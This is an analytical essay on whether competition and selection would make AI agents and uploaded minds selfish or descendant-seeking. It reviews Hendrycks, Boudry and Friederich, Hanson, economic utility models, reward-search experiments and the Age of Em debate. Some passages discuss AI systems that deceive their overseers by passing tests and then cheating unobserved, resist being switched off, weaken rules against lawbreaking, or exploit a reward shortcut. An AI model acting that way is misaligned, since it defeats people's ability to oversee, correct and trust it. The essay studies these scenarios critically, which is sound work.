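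Boudry and Friederich make this point against Hendrycks, who expects selection to produce selfish AI agents. He illustrates the process with an imaginary market. Companies give their agents goals along with rules such as "don't break the law", and a less scrupulous company changes the rule to "don't get caught breaking the law". With more options, its agent sometimes makes more money, so rivals copy it. After many rounds, the most common agents are those with the weakest rules.

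Boudry and Friederich object that Hendrycks uses a minimal definition of natural selection to argue that AI systems will evolve, but then predicts traits that only blind selection tends to produce. When they wrote, people still decided which AI systems to develop, release and withdraw. They argue that selfishness should be a disadvantage as long as people prefer obliging systems.

Hendrycks anticipates this objection in an appendix. He says that people who choose between AI systems are competing too, and they mostly choose whatever keeps them competitive. If one developer rejects selfish agents, another may build them and win. He therefore sees little use in distinguishing artificial from natural selection in such a competitive industry.

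Competition doesn't always work that way. Boudry and Friederich note that flying has become much safer even though airlines compete fiercely, because passengers want safety and governments insist on it. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing in 1988 contributed to its bankruptcy. They say the same of nuclear power, which critics had expected to become more dangerous as companies raced to build cheap reactors. These examples show that a market can punish danger when customers and regulators can see it. They are weaker evidence about hidden motives, since it is hard to check why a machine is being helpful.

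A selfish machine might also deceive its breeders. Boudry and Friederich reply that this assumes the machine is already selfish, when selection was supposed to explain its selfishness. For natural selection to produce selfishness, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last without its designers noticing and selecting against the change, and Boudry and Friederich know of no good reason to expect that. Their reply is fair about the origin of selfishness, but if selfishness arose in some other way, deception could help it spread.

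The two sides agree about what would happen without human control. If AI systems copied themselves unsupervised and competed for computing power and money, Boudry and Friederich would expect them to seek dominance and resist being switched off. Boudry repeats the point in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), calling Darwinian selection a proven way of producing selfish and aggressive creatures, in software as well as in living things. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he finds a similar division in other researchers' work between "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which nobody does.

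Boudry and Friederich also suggest that blind selection may be losing its influence on Earth. They say a superintelligent machine would hardly let a bumbling process shape it when it could plan its own development. But planning doesn't by itself end selection. If several lineages plan their own futures, those whose plans leave more successors will still become more common. To prevent this, the planners would have to agree on limits and enforce them.

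Hanson wrote *On Evolved Values* before either of these papers, but his remarks about mobs and governments imply an answer to the breeders. Whoever controls reproduction becomes part of the environment, and selection then favours those who please the controller in order to have more descendants. On this view, a friendly artificial servant is like a courtier who flatters the king to secure his family's future.

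Dogs are only weak evidence against this argument. Breeders seem to have made them fond of people without giving them an underlying plan to have puppies, but dogs couldn't form such a plan. If breeders worked with creatures that could, and judged them only by behaviour, a clever one that wanted descendants might pass every test and then cheat when nobody was watching. If breeders could read motives directly, they would have good reason to keep the creature that really cared and reject the schemer. Software may be easier to inspect than a brain, so loyalty could last as a final goal in digital minds.

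Hanson has since moved some way in this direction. In *More On Evolved Values*, he still expects agents to know, somewhere inside, that they want long-term evolutionary influence. But he now thinks the conscious mind works like a press secretary, whose job is to make a good impression on others. The values it declares show which groups the agent belongs to and what those groups hold sacred. Agents would declare different values because they wanted different allies, and the more closely others could watch their decisions, the less those decisions could depart from their declared values. Hanson concludes that evolved values would be closer to present human ones than he had realised. Such an agent's conscious life might seem quite familiar to us, even though the part of it that made the decisions wanted only descendants.

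Even if Hanson's argument failed for domesticated minds, it would still apply to their breeders if there were many of them, because breeders would compete and those who left more successors would become more common. The result could be a small class of owners who wanted descendants and a vast population of workers who wanted to be useful. If there were only one breeder, with no rivals and no successors that differed from it, selection among breeders would stop, and Hanson concedes that stopping evolution would block his conclusion.

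### The premises that matter most

The premises about variation and inheritance are fairly safe as long as more than one lineage exists, because even a tiny reproductive advantage is enough if the share of offspring who lose the desire for descendants is smaller still. Hanson's argument depends more heavily on the premise that competition lasts. If open competition ended after ten thousand years, only 400 human generations would have passed, and a type that began at one in a million would need an advantage of about 3.5 percent per generation to reach half the population. Fast copying would give uploads more generations in that time, so they would need a smaller advantage in each, but only if nobody controlled who could copy.

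The argument depends just as much on the premise that an explicit goal works better than a bundle of drives. If that premise is false, the argument fails however long selection runs. Hendrycks doesn't need the premise, because by selfishness he means behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. His example is male lions, which often kill cubs fathered by other males. As far as anyone knows, they do this without wanting descendants, but it makes the mothers ready to mate again sooner, so these males leave more offspring than gentler ones would.

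## Whether evolved minds come to want offspring directly

Humans know how reproduction works, yet they mostly want things other than descendants. This is puzzling if a conscious desire for descendants would guide behaviour better than a bundle of drives, because clever animals might then be expected to have one already. Several economists have tried to explain why natural selection left people caring about food, sex and status for their own sake. Their models also imply that a creature with enough knowledge would do better to want only offspring, so the models are useful for thinking about digital descendants who know far more than people do.

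### Why people want food as well as children

Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, compares natural selection to an employer who cannot watch an employee at work. The employer could write an instruction for every situation, or reward results and let the employee choose the means. Fixed instructions suit an animal whose surroundings never change. But when surroundings do change, an animal can see things that its genes cannot contain, such as where the fruit is this week. It therefore does better if it inherits likes and dislikes and works out for itself how to satisfy them. Economists describe these likes and dislikes with a utility function, which ranks outcomes.

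Likes also take less information to specify than instructions do. Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, considers a creature that has to choose between foods in pairs. With 100 foods there are 4,950 possible pairs, so the creature would need 4,950 instructions, whereas 100 values, one for each food, would settle every choice. Robson adds that if the creature's likes match the rate at which outcomes lead to offspring, a simple rule of thumb will guide it to the best of several gambles with unknown odds, even if it has no idea of probability.

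None of this explains why the creature should like food for its own sake. It could want only offspring and learn from experience which foods led to more of them. Robson objects that no individual has enough offspring to learn this.

Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, illustrate the problem with two options. Option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3, while option B reverses these probabilities. A creature that doesn't know this tries each option once, keeps whichever produced more, and tosses a coin if they tie. It sees A do better with probability 4/9, B do better with probability 1/9, and a tie with probability 4/9. It settles on B, the worse option, one time in three, and averages about 1.56 offspring from its final choice. A creature born preferring A always chooses it and averages about 1.67, so its type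 grows 7 percent faster per generation.

The mistake becomes rarer as trials accumulate. After ten trials of each option, the creature would choose B about 6 percent of the time, and after a hundred trials less than once in a million. A human parent can't run a hundred trials, but a thousand copies of an upload could pool their records. Digital descendants could therefore avoid the small-sample problem, as long as conditions stayed the same long enough for old records to remain relevant. They would find it harder to learn what leads to more descendants in the long run, because results for the tenth generation take ten generations to arrive.

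Vromen (2003), in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, criticises Robson for ignoring relevant ideas from other evolutionary theory, and argues that including them gives a somewhat different picture of human behaviour. Robson's scenarios show that inherited tastes could have been an advantage, but not that human tastes arose in this way.

### A creature that misjudges hunger

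Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, start from a different limit. Their creature reasons about consequences but has a poor grasp of how the world works. It finds food and must decide whether to take it. If it does, it survives to reproduce with probability *p*, which depends on how dangerous the food is to reach. If it doesn't, that probability is *q*. It should take the food whenever *p* is greater than *q*, but it has only its estimates, *p*′ and *q*′.

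The creature gets a utility of 1 from surviving to reproduce and an extra utility *y* from the act of eating. It takes the food whenever

*y* + *p*′ − *q*′ > 0.

If *y* is zero, the creature wants only to reproduce and eats only as a means to that. Samuelson and Swinkels prove that this is best only if the creature's judgement is right on average when the two options seem equally good to it. If food is really the better choice in those cases, a creature that enjoys eating will reproduce more often.

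In one of their examples, *p* is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and the creature perceives it correctly. The true value of *q* is always 1/3, but the creature's estimate of it is a random number between 0 and 1. Without a taste for eating, the creature is undecided when its estimate of *q* equals *p*. In those cases *p* averages 1/2, so leaving the food is on average a mistake. The best taste for eating is *y* = 1/3. The creature is then undecided when its estimate of *q* exceeds *p* by 1/3, which can happen only if *p* is between 0 and 2/3. In those cases *p* averages 1/3, the true value of *q*, so the choice makes no difference on average when the creature is undecided.

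The chance of surviving to reproduce follows from these assumptions:

| What the creature wants | What it believes about going hungry | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Only offspring | A random guess | 50% |
| Offspring, plus a taste for eating of 1/3 | A random guess | 52.5% |
| Only offspring | The truth | 55.6% |
| Offspring, plus a taste for eating of 1/3 | The truth | 50% |

The taste gives an ignorant creature a 4.9 percent advantage, enough to take its type from one in a million to half the population in about 290 generations. But a creature that knew the truth and wanted only offspring would have a further 5.9 percent advantage over the ignorant one with the taste, and could overtake it from the same starting point in about 240 generations. The last row, the most interesting for the distant future, shows a creature that learned the truth but kept the taste. It would eat every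 time, however dangerous the food, and would do no better than the ignorant creature without the taste, because the taste helps only by offsetting a particular error.

Samuelson and Swinkels argue that natural selection can adjust a creature's desires more easily than its beliefs. Random mutations can slightly increase an animal's taste for carrots, and selection will keep the change if it works. Building in knowledge of vitamin A and all its effects on the body would take vastly more trial and error. They point out that a couple of dozen pages can describe basic grammar, of which people seem to have some inborn knowledge, whereas even today's rudimentary knowledge of nutrition would fill thousands.

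This constraint hardly applies to digital minds, since a copy can start life with access to everything its lineage has learned. The more a creature understands about how its behaviour leads to offspring, the fewer separate desires it needs. As Samuelson and Swinkels note, an animal that likes sex and knows which behaviour leads to it doesn't need to enjoy courtship. If it also understood how sex led to offspring and wanted offspring, it wouldn't need to enjoy sex. A creature that understood the whole chain would need only the desire for offspring, which is the outcome Hanson predicts.

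Tastes will be strongest where a creature's own judgement is least informative, even if the act is no more valuable than others. Samuelson and Swinkels give blinking as an example. People can partly control it, but the urge to blink becomes overwhelming within seconds, presumably because people hardly ever have good evidence that they should stop.

They explain temptation in a similar way. A hunter may judge well whether a hunt is too dangerous but judge poorly whether it is safe to skip a meal when a famine might come. Such a hunter does best if leaving a steak within reach uneaten causes some distress, but going without a steak that would require a hunt does not. If distant descendants also knew much more about some situations than others, they too might feel torn between what they believed and what they wanted.

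### How much weight offspring should have

Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, a preliminary paper, work out how the best mixture of desires changes as a creature's own information improves. The creature chooses an action *x*, and its fitness is −(*x* − *σ*)², so it does best when *x* matches some unknown feature of the world, *σ*. Two pieces of information bear on *σ*. One is *s*, which summarises what worked for its ancestors, and the other is *t*, which the creature observes for itself. The best action is a weighted average,

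*x* = λ*s* + (1 − λ)*t*,

where λ is the share of the total precision that comes from the ancestral information. The creature doesn't know *s*, but its desires can take *s* into account. It will choose the best action if it maximises

fitness − [λ/(1 − λ)] × (*x* − *s*)².

The second term works like an inherited reluctance to stray from what worked before. Its weight, λ/(1 − λ), equals the precision of the ancestral information divided by the precision of the creature's own. The weight is 1 if the two are equally precise, but falls to 0.01 if the creature's own information is a hundred times as precise, and the creature then wants almost nothing but offspring.

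Rayo and Robson illustrate this with a hike across Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic. Hikers worry more about polar bears than about rivers, although rivers are the greater danger overall because hikers meet so many of them. Hikers seldom have a good reason to approach a polar bear, so an inborn fear of large carnivores serves them well. But they often have good reasons to cross a river, and the hiker on the bank is the best judge of those reasons.

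Offspring themselves appear in the formula whenever the creature has useful information of its own. Samuelson and Swinkels likewise find that putting no value on success would always be harmful. So neither model favours a clever creature moved only by drives. Both support Hanson's expectation that a direct desire for descendants would help intelligent creatures, but they support his further claim, that this desire would replace every other final goal, only for creatures with complete knowledge.

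Rayo and Robson also describe two other designs that would lead to the same choices: a creature that knows everything its ancestors learned and wants only offspring, and an automaton with a fixed response to every observation. They conclude that humans' mixture of tastes and reasoning may be a harmless accident of history, since selection cannot favour one design over another if both behave identically. This poses a difficulty for Hanson's premise, because an explicit goal will displace a set of drives only if it leads to better choices somewhere or uses fewer resources.

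Hanson thinks wanting offspring directly would lead to better choices in varied and changing environments. Robson also starts from new environments, but he uses them to explain why creatures want things like food. They can both be right, because different things can change. If fruit moves from valley to valley but still nourishes whoever eats it, a taste for fruit works in every valley. If fruit stops leading to offspring, as sex did for people with contraception, the taste no longer works, but a creature that wanted offspring directly would adapt. A final goal works best when it targets something the creature can measure and that reliably leads to descendants. For digital minds, that might be computing power.

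The goal must also give useful guidance from day to day. Rayo and Becker (2007), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, treat happiness as a tool for comparing options and ask how it should work if its range and precision are limited. Suppose a forager can feel only 100 grades of pleasure. If those grades covered harvests from 0 to 1,000 fruits, a tree offering 52 fruits would feel the same as one offering 58. The forager could easily tell the two trees apart if the grades covered only harvests of 50 to 60 fruits.

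Rayo and Becker's 2005 draft of *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* shows that in the simplest case the best scale for happiness has only two levels. Results above a threshold feel good and the rest feel bad, and the threshold is close to what the creature could achieve on average by choosing well. The threshold rises as circumstances improve, which would explain why people get used to good fortune and compare themselves with their neighbours. On such a scale, happiness that depended on the total number of descendants in the year one million would be useless for choosing between two trees. Even a creature that wanted descendants above all would need signals about more immediate results. But a digital mind could record its estimates as precisely as it liked, so it might not need those signals to be feelings.

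### Searching for the best reward by computer

Computer experiments can separate what a creature wants from what makes it succeed. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns to repeat those that bring a higher numerical reward. An engineer usually writes the reward function, which determines how much reward the program gets. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that nobody wrote one for living things, so evolution must have produced some kind of inner preference. Researchers can imitate this by giving many programs different reward functions, scoring the programs on a separate measure of fitness, and keeping the reward functions that lead to high scores.

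David Ackley and Michael Littman's 1991 paper *Interactions between Learning and Evolution* reported an early experiment of this sort. Each simulated creature had two neural networks. An inherited network that stayed fixed for life rated how good the creature's situation was. The other network chose actions and learned from those ratings. Populations that combined evolution with learning survived better than those with only one. The experiment showed that useful drives can evolve, but it couldn't compare them with a direct desire for descendants because the creatures had no notion of offspring.

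Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis, Andrew Barto and Jonathan Sorg made a more direct comparison in 2010 by searching for the reward function that gave the highest fitness. In one of their tasks, fitness depended on how often an agent was not hungry, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The best reward function also encouraged the agent to avoid thirst, although thirst did not directly affect its fitness. In another task, the agent looked for food in a simple grid. *Intrinsic motivations and open-ended learning* (2019) reports that the agent did best when it was rewarded for opening the boxes that hid food as well as for seeking the food. According to *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023), such rewards captured both regularities shared by many environments and details of how a particular agent interacted with its surroundings. The near-exhaustive search for these rewards was very slow, which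 restricted the experiments to small worlds.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis argued in another 2010 paper that the benefit comes from the agent's limits. *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (2014) explains that a limited agent that pursues the true objective may do worse at it than one that pursues something else. For example, suppose an agent can plan only one step ahead and is two steps from food, with a closed box in between. If it wants only food, opening the box looks no better than standing still. If it also likes opening boxes, it will open the box and then see the food. An agent that could plan two steps ahead would open the box even if it wanted only food.

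An agent without limits that was rewarded for fitness would choose the actions that maximised fitness, and no other reward could improve on that. The best reward can therefore differ from fitness only because agents have limits. This agrees with the economic models, but it doesn't show how quickly the difference disappears as agents get cleverer. An agent might need to be only slightly cleverer to do without a taste for boxes, but enormously cleverer to do without affection.

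*Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) takes the opposite approach and gives simulated creatures a reward that matches their fitness. Maximising the reward then maximises fitness, so learning can achieve what would otherwise take selection many generations. But the designers supply the link between reward and fitness, which Samuelson and Swinkels's creature doesn't know. The link also keeps changing, because each creature's fitness depends on what the others have learned.

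Researchers have since used faster methods on harder tasks. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) reviews this work. One group it mentions learned rewards over many simulated lifetimes, and those rewards also helped other kinds of agent and kept helping when the rules of the environment changed. If this held more widely, the same drives might suit minds with different designs. Another group expected a search for rewards to be most useful when agents have short lives and face varied or changing environments. But Hanson expects an explicit goal to win in varied environments, so variety alone doesn't settle the matter.

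Drives can also go badly wrong. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* describes an experiment in which researchers gave a curious agent a television and let it change the channel. The television drastically slowed the agent's learning, although it sometimes still mastered its task. In a separate study, an agent rewarded for satisfying an internal need found that it could use a reset action to collect the reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. These failures resemble contraception, because a new option let the agent satisfy a drive without achieving the drive's purpose. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* suggests that some drives could make up for one another's weaknesses, which might be a reason to have several.

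Biological theories of reward also have a gap. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) discusses theories in which reward comes from keeping the body's essential variables, such as temperature, within safe limits. These theories explain why a cold animal seeks warmth, but rely on evolution to explain the limits themselves. The paper argues that a formal theory of goals would need a formal theory of the evolution behind them.

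None of these reward experiments tests Hanson's premise directly, because the agents cannot understand what a descendant is. Populations of language-model agents could come closer, since they can state a goal and make plans in words. An experimenter could tell some agents to leave as many copies as possible, give others a mixture of social and exploratory goals, and let both kinds compete in changing conditions. If the economic models are right, agents with the explicit goal should do better as the experimenter allows them more information and more time to plan. But Millidge observes that language models already have a good grasp of human values because they learn from human writing. Any friendliness that survived in such a population might therefore come from human culture, so the experiment would be weak evidence that competition can create friendliness in agents that start without it.

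### Drives as solutions to recurring problems

Millidge thinks competition might give digital minds drives like ours. He argues that many mammals share the basic human drives because those drives solve problems that any group of competing agents will face. Affection and friendship hold together partners who help one another in trouble. Play and curiosity lead a learner to try things whose value it doesn't yet know. Anger makes an animal punish cheats. Millidge even defends envy, because it helps stop any one member from becoming so powerful that it can ignore the others, which would break down cooperation.

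Cooperation has evolved independently many times, so Millidge thinks a society of artificial minds might develop similar motives. Human societies have turned their experience of cooperation into abstract values such as honour and justice, which each generation refines and teaches to the next. Theft usually provokes retaliation, even if a particular thief might get away with it, and Millidge sees a rule like "thou shalt not steal" as a summary of that calculation, which is too long to repeat every time.

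He expects such values to evolve only when agents have roughly equal power, gain from dealing with one another, communicate well, and remember who cheated. There must also be some cheating to prevent, and agents must lack the computing power to work out the best response every time. Power doesn't have to be exactly equal, because even the strongest agent may be weaker than all the others together, and then it has to worry about alliances.

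Millidge admits that artificial minds might not meet these conditions. If they could read one another's thoughts, deception might become impossible, and values that exist to prevent it would lose their purpose. Two minds might merge instead of learning to trust each other. Minds with a single obsession would have less to trade than people, who want many things. And very capable minds might calculate the best moment to betray a partner, even if they always concluded that they never should. Such a society would look civilised from outside but would have no values in the moral philosopher's sense.

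### Strategy, other drives and false friends

One commenter on Millidge's talk argues that Millidge conflates two distinctions. The first is whether an agent cares about its friends for their own sake or is friendly as a means to something else. The second is whether an agent that is friendly as a means works out each time that friendliness serves its goals, or worked it out once and made friendliness a habit. Limited computing power explains why an agent would form the habit, but not why it would care about friends for their own sake.

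The difference matters because people drop habits easily. The commenter had used one kind of appointment calendar for five years, and switched as soon as somebody suggested a better one. An agent that was friendly out of habit would abandon its friends once it noticed they were no longer useful, perhaps a little later than an agent that calculated every time. The commenter considers neither a real friend. The commenter adds that a capable planner could work out when to explore, play or retaliate without any drive to do so, and that this should be no harder than working out quantum mechanics.

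This is a good reply to Millidge's argument as he states it, but Samuelson and Swinkels offer a better argument for his view. If agents consistently underestimate how much they gain from loyal friendships, those that value friends for their own sake will do better than those that value them only for the expected gain. The commenter could answer that a sufficiently self-aware agent would notice the error and correct for it. It would then act as if it valued its friends for their own sake, without changing its final goal. So the argument depends on whether descendants could find and correct their own consistent errors.

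Copying gives digital minds another alternative to friendship. The same commenter points out that an artificial mind that acquires more chips can run more copies of itself on them. A team of copies with the same goal would need fewer emotions to hold it together than a team of strangers, so Millidge's argument would apply mainly to relations between lineages. The commenter compares Millidge's reasoning to a mistake that Yudkowsky attributed to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who thought that a drive to compress sensory data would lead an AI to do science and art. Science and art satisfy that drive better than idleness does, but an AI could satisfy it far better by producing data that looked random and then revealing the simple key to it. Similarly, friendship may work better than constant fighting but worse than an option people lack, such as copying themselves.

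Even if drives remain useful, our descendants' drives may differ from ours. Another commenter thinks evolution could have found several different sets of drives that led to offspring, and imagines tool-using animals with social instincts "as different from ours as a crab leg is from a mouse leg". Affection in animals ranges from merely associating a companion with food to seeking out a particular companion, grooming it, feeling better in its presence and trying to further its interests. Competition seems more likely to recreate the simpler kind, because many different mechanisms could produce a preference for useful partners.

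Others in the discussion doubt that people should welcome the result. Corporations have reputations and keep agreements, but one commenter says a world of only corporations "would be a dead one". Machines that trusted one another might feel nothing, or might not extend their trust to humans. Someone concedes in reply that competition doesn't reliably produce goodness, but maintains that it has done so at least once, in human evolution. That is a fair point, but we can't tell from one case how often competition among very different minds would do the same.

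### Abler minds with limits of their own

Digital descendants would largely be free of some of the limits in these models. They could inherit knowledge directly, pool the experience of many copies, and measure small differences precisely. Each of these abilities favours a direct desire for descendants over inherited tastes.

Other limits would remain, because a creature needs to know more as its abilities grow. Nobody can calculate how a decision today will affect the number of descendants thousands of generations later. Robson cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who argues that rational species make one another's environments more complex, so each must become more rational to cope. A mind a million times more capable than a human's might find equally capable competitors as hard to predict as people find one another.

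Such a mind would need shortcuts, but it might not value them for their own sake. Robson compares a utility function to the scores in the chess computer Deep Blue. The program could search only a limited number of moves ahead, so it scored the resulting positions by which pieces were left and where they stood. But a chess program will give up its queen if it finds a forced win. Digital minds could likewise use friendship or curiosity as a good guide to what produces descendants, and override it whenever they could predict further ahead. They would then behave much as Millidge expects, but descendants would be all they wanted, as Hanson predicts.

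A taste can survive as a final goal only if it is sometimes better not to override it. That could happen if a mind's attempts to correct itself made matters worse, or if a clever rival could talk it out of a useful fear. Samuelson and Swinkels mention the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux's point that automatic responses, such as freezing in danger, have been tested over a long time, unlike a new chain of reasoning. Partners who could inspect a mind might also insist on loyalty that it couldn't reason away. But the television and the reset action show the drawback of a drive that cannot adapt, and a million years would bring many new options.

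A taste could also survive because it barely reduced reproduction. Suppose a love of music left a lineage with one fewer descendant in 10,000 each generation. At 25 years a generation, a rare type without that love would still be rare after a million years, but at one generation a day it could take over within centuries. Tastes that reduce reproduction only slightly are therefore fairly likely to last in slow-breeding creatures, but much less likely to last in minds that copy themselves quickly.

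So descendants that are far abler than humans but still limited would probably want offspring directly, and more strongly than people do, while also having some other final goals. Those other goals would be most likely to last where the descendants made consistent errors of judgement that they couldn't correct, or where the goals reduced reproduction too little for selection to remove them. An upload would start with a full set of human tastes, some of which might survive for these reasons. A mind that engineers or selection built from scratch would have tastes suited to its own errors, and there is little reason to expect those errors to be the same as a human's.

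## Uploaded minds, from faithful copies to rebuilt ones

An upload would start with all the tastes of the person it was copied from, but its successors might not keep them. Employers could change the mix of uploads by choosing whom to copy. Later they might favour copies that cared more about their group than about themselves, and eventually engineers might take uploaded minds apart and use the pieces separately.

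### Intact copies

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) gives the most detailed forecast of the first uploads. Hanson expects them to be recognisably human because engineers can copy a brain without understanding it. In Scientific American's *When Simulations Replace Reality*, he compares a brain to an old computer program. A programmer can run the program on a new computer by writing an emulator of the old one, without learning how the program works. But someone who doesn't understand a program can't safely redesign it. Hanson therefore assumes that engineers will find perhaps a thousand useful small "tweaks" to uploaded brains, but won't be able to reorganise them.

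Employers would copy some people far more than others. Hanson calls all the copies of one person a clan, and expects the thousand most productive clans to earn most of the wages. He told Klein (2016), in *Q&A With Robin Hanson*, that most uploads would be copies of "the best few hundred humans". He thinks they would be about as elite as today's billionaires, heads of state and Olympic champions. He also thinks they would tend to be married, religious, conscientious, agreeable and calm, and to rise early.

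Selection this strict can shift the average personality a long way, but choosing among existing people can't produce a motive that none of them had. A thousand people out of eight billion is one in eight million. If productivity followed a bell curve, everyone chosen would be more than five standard deviations above the average. If conscientiousness also had a correlation of 0.3 with productivity, the average clan would be about 1.6 standard deviations more conscientious than the average person, which is more than about 95 percent of people. Clans would still differ in conscientiousness almost as much as people do now, because a correlation that weak leaves 91 percent of the variation unexplained. These numbers are only illustrative, since bell curves are unreliable so far from the average.

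Hanson expects these uploads to work about 12 hours of each day they experience, for wages that barely cover the rent of their computers. Six such days would make a 72-hour week, and in *Caplan on Age of Em* he points out that men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850. He also expects poverty to bring back some of the values of farming societies, such as honour, order, religion and hard work, at the expense of leisure and variety. In the book's *Introduction*, he calls the present age a "dreamtime", in which wealth protects people from the consequences of behaviour that doesn't help them survive or reproduce. Uploads would not have that protection. They wouldn't need sex to reproduce, and some might suppress the desire for it, but Hanson thinks most would still want romance and lasting partners.

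Most of the work would fall to "spurs", copies that start at the beginning of a working day and end or retire by its close. An upload that works 12 hours a day needs a computer for all 24, while a rested copy that runs only while it works needs one for 12. Hanson puts the saving at a factor of two or three, although employers lose whatever the spur learned from the task.

Hanson doesn't expect uploads to regard the end of a spur as a death. If an upload makes a spur for an afternoon's work, the upload loses only the memory of that afternoon when the spur ends. Hanson thinks it will see the spur as a part of itself that it chose not to remember. The spur has to agree, but it held the same opinions as the upload until that afternoon. Members of a clan would trust one another more than families or identical twins do today, and clans would borrow money, negotiate wages and take part in politics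 as units.

The era would last a year or two of calendar time, with the economy doubling every month or so, until some further change ended it. A typical upload would run a thousand times as fast as a human brain, so one or two thousand subjective years would pass in that time. Hanson expects an upload's useful career to last about a hundred subjective years, or about five weeks of calendar time.

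Ten or twenty successive careers leave little time for gradual selection. A motive that began in one upload in a million would have to double relative to its rivals in every generation to reach half the population in 20 generations. A popular clan could copy itself much faster, but its copies would inherit the motives of the person scanned. Most of the change in this era would therefore come at the start, when employers chose whom to copy.

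Hanson told Klein that he didn't know what would follow. In *Finale*, the book's closing chapter, he says some readers of his drafts were disappointed that he covered only the next era. He answered that understanding it was a good first step to understanding later ones. The 2016 review *The Age of Em* calls the book too conservative to deal with eras in which stranger minds may dominate. Even a perfect forecast of that two-year era would leave nearly all of a million-year period unexplained.

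### The dispute over docile copies

Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, doubts that even the first uploads would resemble ordinary people. In *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, he points out that Hanson reasons by analogy with humans in general but expects employers to copy only a select few. Caplan thinks employers would choose the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who have little personal life and serve without complaint.

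Caplan also expects copies to be enslaved. In a post on Econlib (2016), he suggests that an owner could run a few dozen copies of someone under life-or-death incentives to learn what that person can achieve, then threaten every later copy with terrible pain if it did less. Threats work badly on free workers because they can quit. They also work badly when a master doesn't know what his slaves are capable of, because he ends up punishing people who are doing their best. A copy would have neither protection, since it couldn't quit and its owner would already know what it could do. In a rejoinder to Hanson, also on Econlib (2016), Caplan gives the example of Stalin's nuclear scientists, who worked in fear of execution and quickly produced a bomb.

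Hanson replies in *Caplan Audits Age of Em* that the best evidence about productive uploads comes from productive people, and that the most productive people he knows are nothing like robots. He asked Caplan for any research showing otherwise. In *Caplan Debate Status*, he argues that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned would either expect decent treatment or die against their will. This is a good point about the first volunteers, but it gives their copies little protection from thieves. Hanson expects most uploads to fear mind-theft because it could lead to torture and slavery.

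Caplan and Hanson also tried to measure how much their dispute matters. Caplan checked 23 quotations from five randomly chosen pages and judged the book 80 percent wrong. Hanson set aside four and counted 12 disagreements among the other 19. Six of these arose because Caplan thought uploads would have no preferences or personality in a human sense.

That claim goes further than Caplan's argument can support. Real humble workaholics have friends, preferences and bad moods, so an economy full of their copies would be strange, but its members would still be recognisable individuals. To get workers with no personality, engineers would have to alter the copies, which both men assume is difficult at this stage. Caplan also says that human nature is largely constant, and that Shakespeare's characters seem as credible to him as modern ones. If so, a faithful copy should be at least as easy to understand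 as those characters are.

*Robin Hanson's Ems* (2016), a review, makes a different criticism, that Hanson expects uploads to be more rational than people usually are. Faithful copies would have human weaknesses too. Competition might bankrupt the clans that reasoned worst, but the winners would only have to be more sensible than other people.

Bill Woolsey, commenting on Caplan's rejoinder, asked why uploads would want there to be as many uploads as possible. Farming populations grew because people wanted sex, but copying is not a side effect of anything uploads enjoy. Still, if one more copy would earn more than its computer costs to rent, somebody can profit by making it, whatever the copy thinks about descendants. The number of uploads could therefore grow enormously before any of them directly wanted descendants, as Hanson predicts they will in the distant future.

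### Copies that accept deletion

Clans become more unusual if their members will die for one another. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) defines a superorganism as a group of related uploads willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. Shulman argues that competition would favour such groups because they could copy and delete their members without objections.

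People work better at some times than at others, and not at all while asleep. A superorganism could save a copy of a member at its most alert. For each short task, it would run a duplicate of that saved copy, delete the duplicate when the task was done, and give the computer to a fresh one. Shulman thinks this could multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour. A self-concerned upload would do the task just as well, but would then want to go on living.

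Deletion would also make it easier to improve workers. A superorganism could teach thousands of copies of one member in different ways, keep the copies that learned most, and start the next round from them. It could do the same with changes to the emulation software that imitate drugs, surgery or altered genes. Most of these changes would leave the copy impaired or mentally ill, so the experiments would be practical only if the superorganism could delete the failures and reuse their computers.

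Shulman describes several states of mind that could make someone accept this treatment:

- A person may think survival consists of psychological continuity, meaning overlapping chains of memory and character. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that this continuity is what matters, whether or not the same individual persists. Someone who agrees may see replacement by last night's copy as no worse than forgetting an evening out.
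- A person may believe that deletion is death and accept it for a cause. A soldier who would die once for her country might do so a hundred million times, provided that other copies could take up her projects and commitments.
- A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, might agree to make way for any upload that would do more good.

A 2009 survey of philosophers gives some idea of how common the first attitude is. It asked about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third of those at the departments surveyed accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. Shulman notes that the question is about a person's own future self, not a sibling copied from the same original. Giving an opinion in a survey is also easier than acting on it when about to be deleted.

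Even a selfish upload has some reason to create loyal copies. Suppose A cares only about its own future selves and makes two copies, B and C. A values B and C equally, so it does best if they care equally about each other. If each cared only about itself, they might waste A's savings on a quarrel. A would therefore want to change its copies' feelings before making them.

Such groups could win in the market because wages would be so low. Suppose a self-concerned upload produces one dollar's worth of goods per hour of computer time, while a superorganism's workers produce a dollar and a half. The superorganism can make a profit until rents reach a dollar and a half, but once they pass a dollar, the self-concerned upload would have to live on savings or stop running. In a less crowded economy, it could be poorer than its rivals and still keep running.

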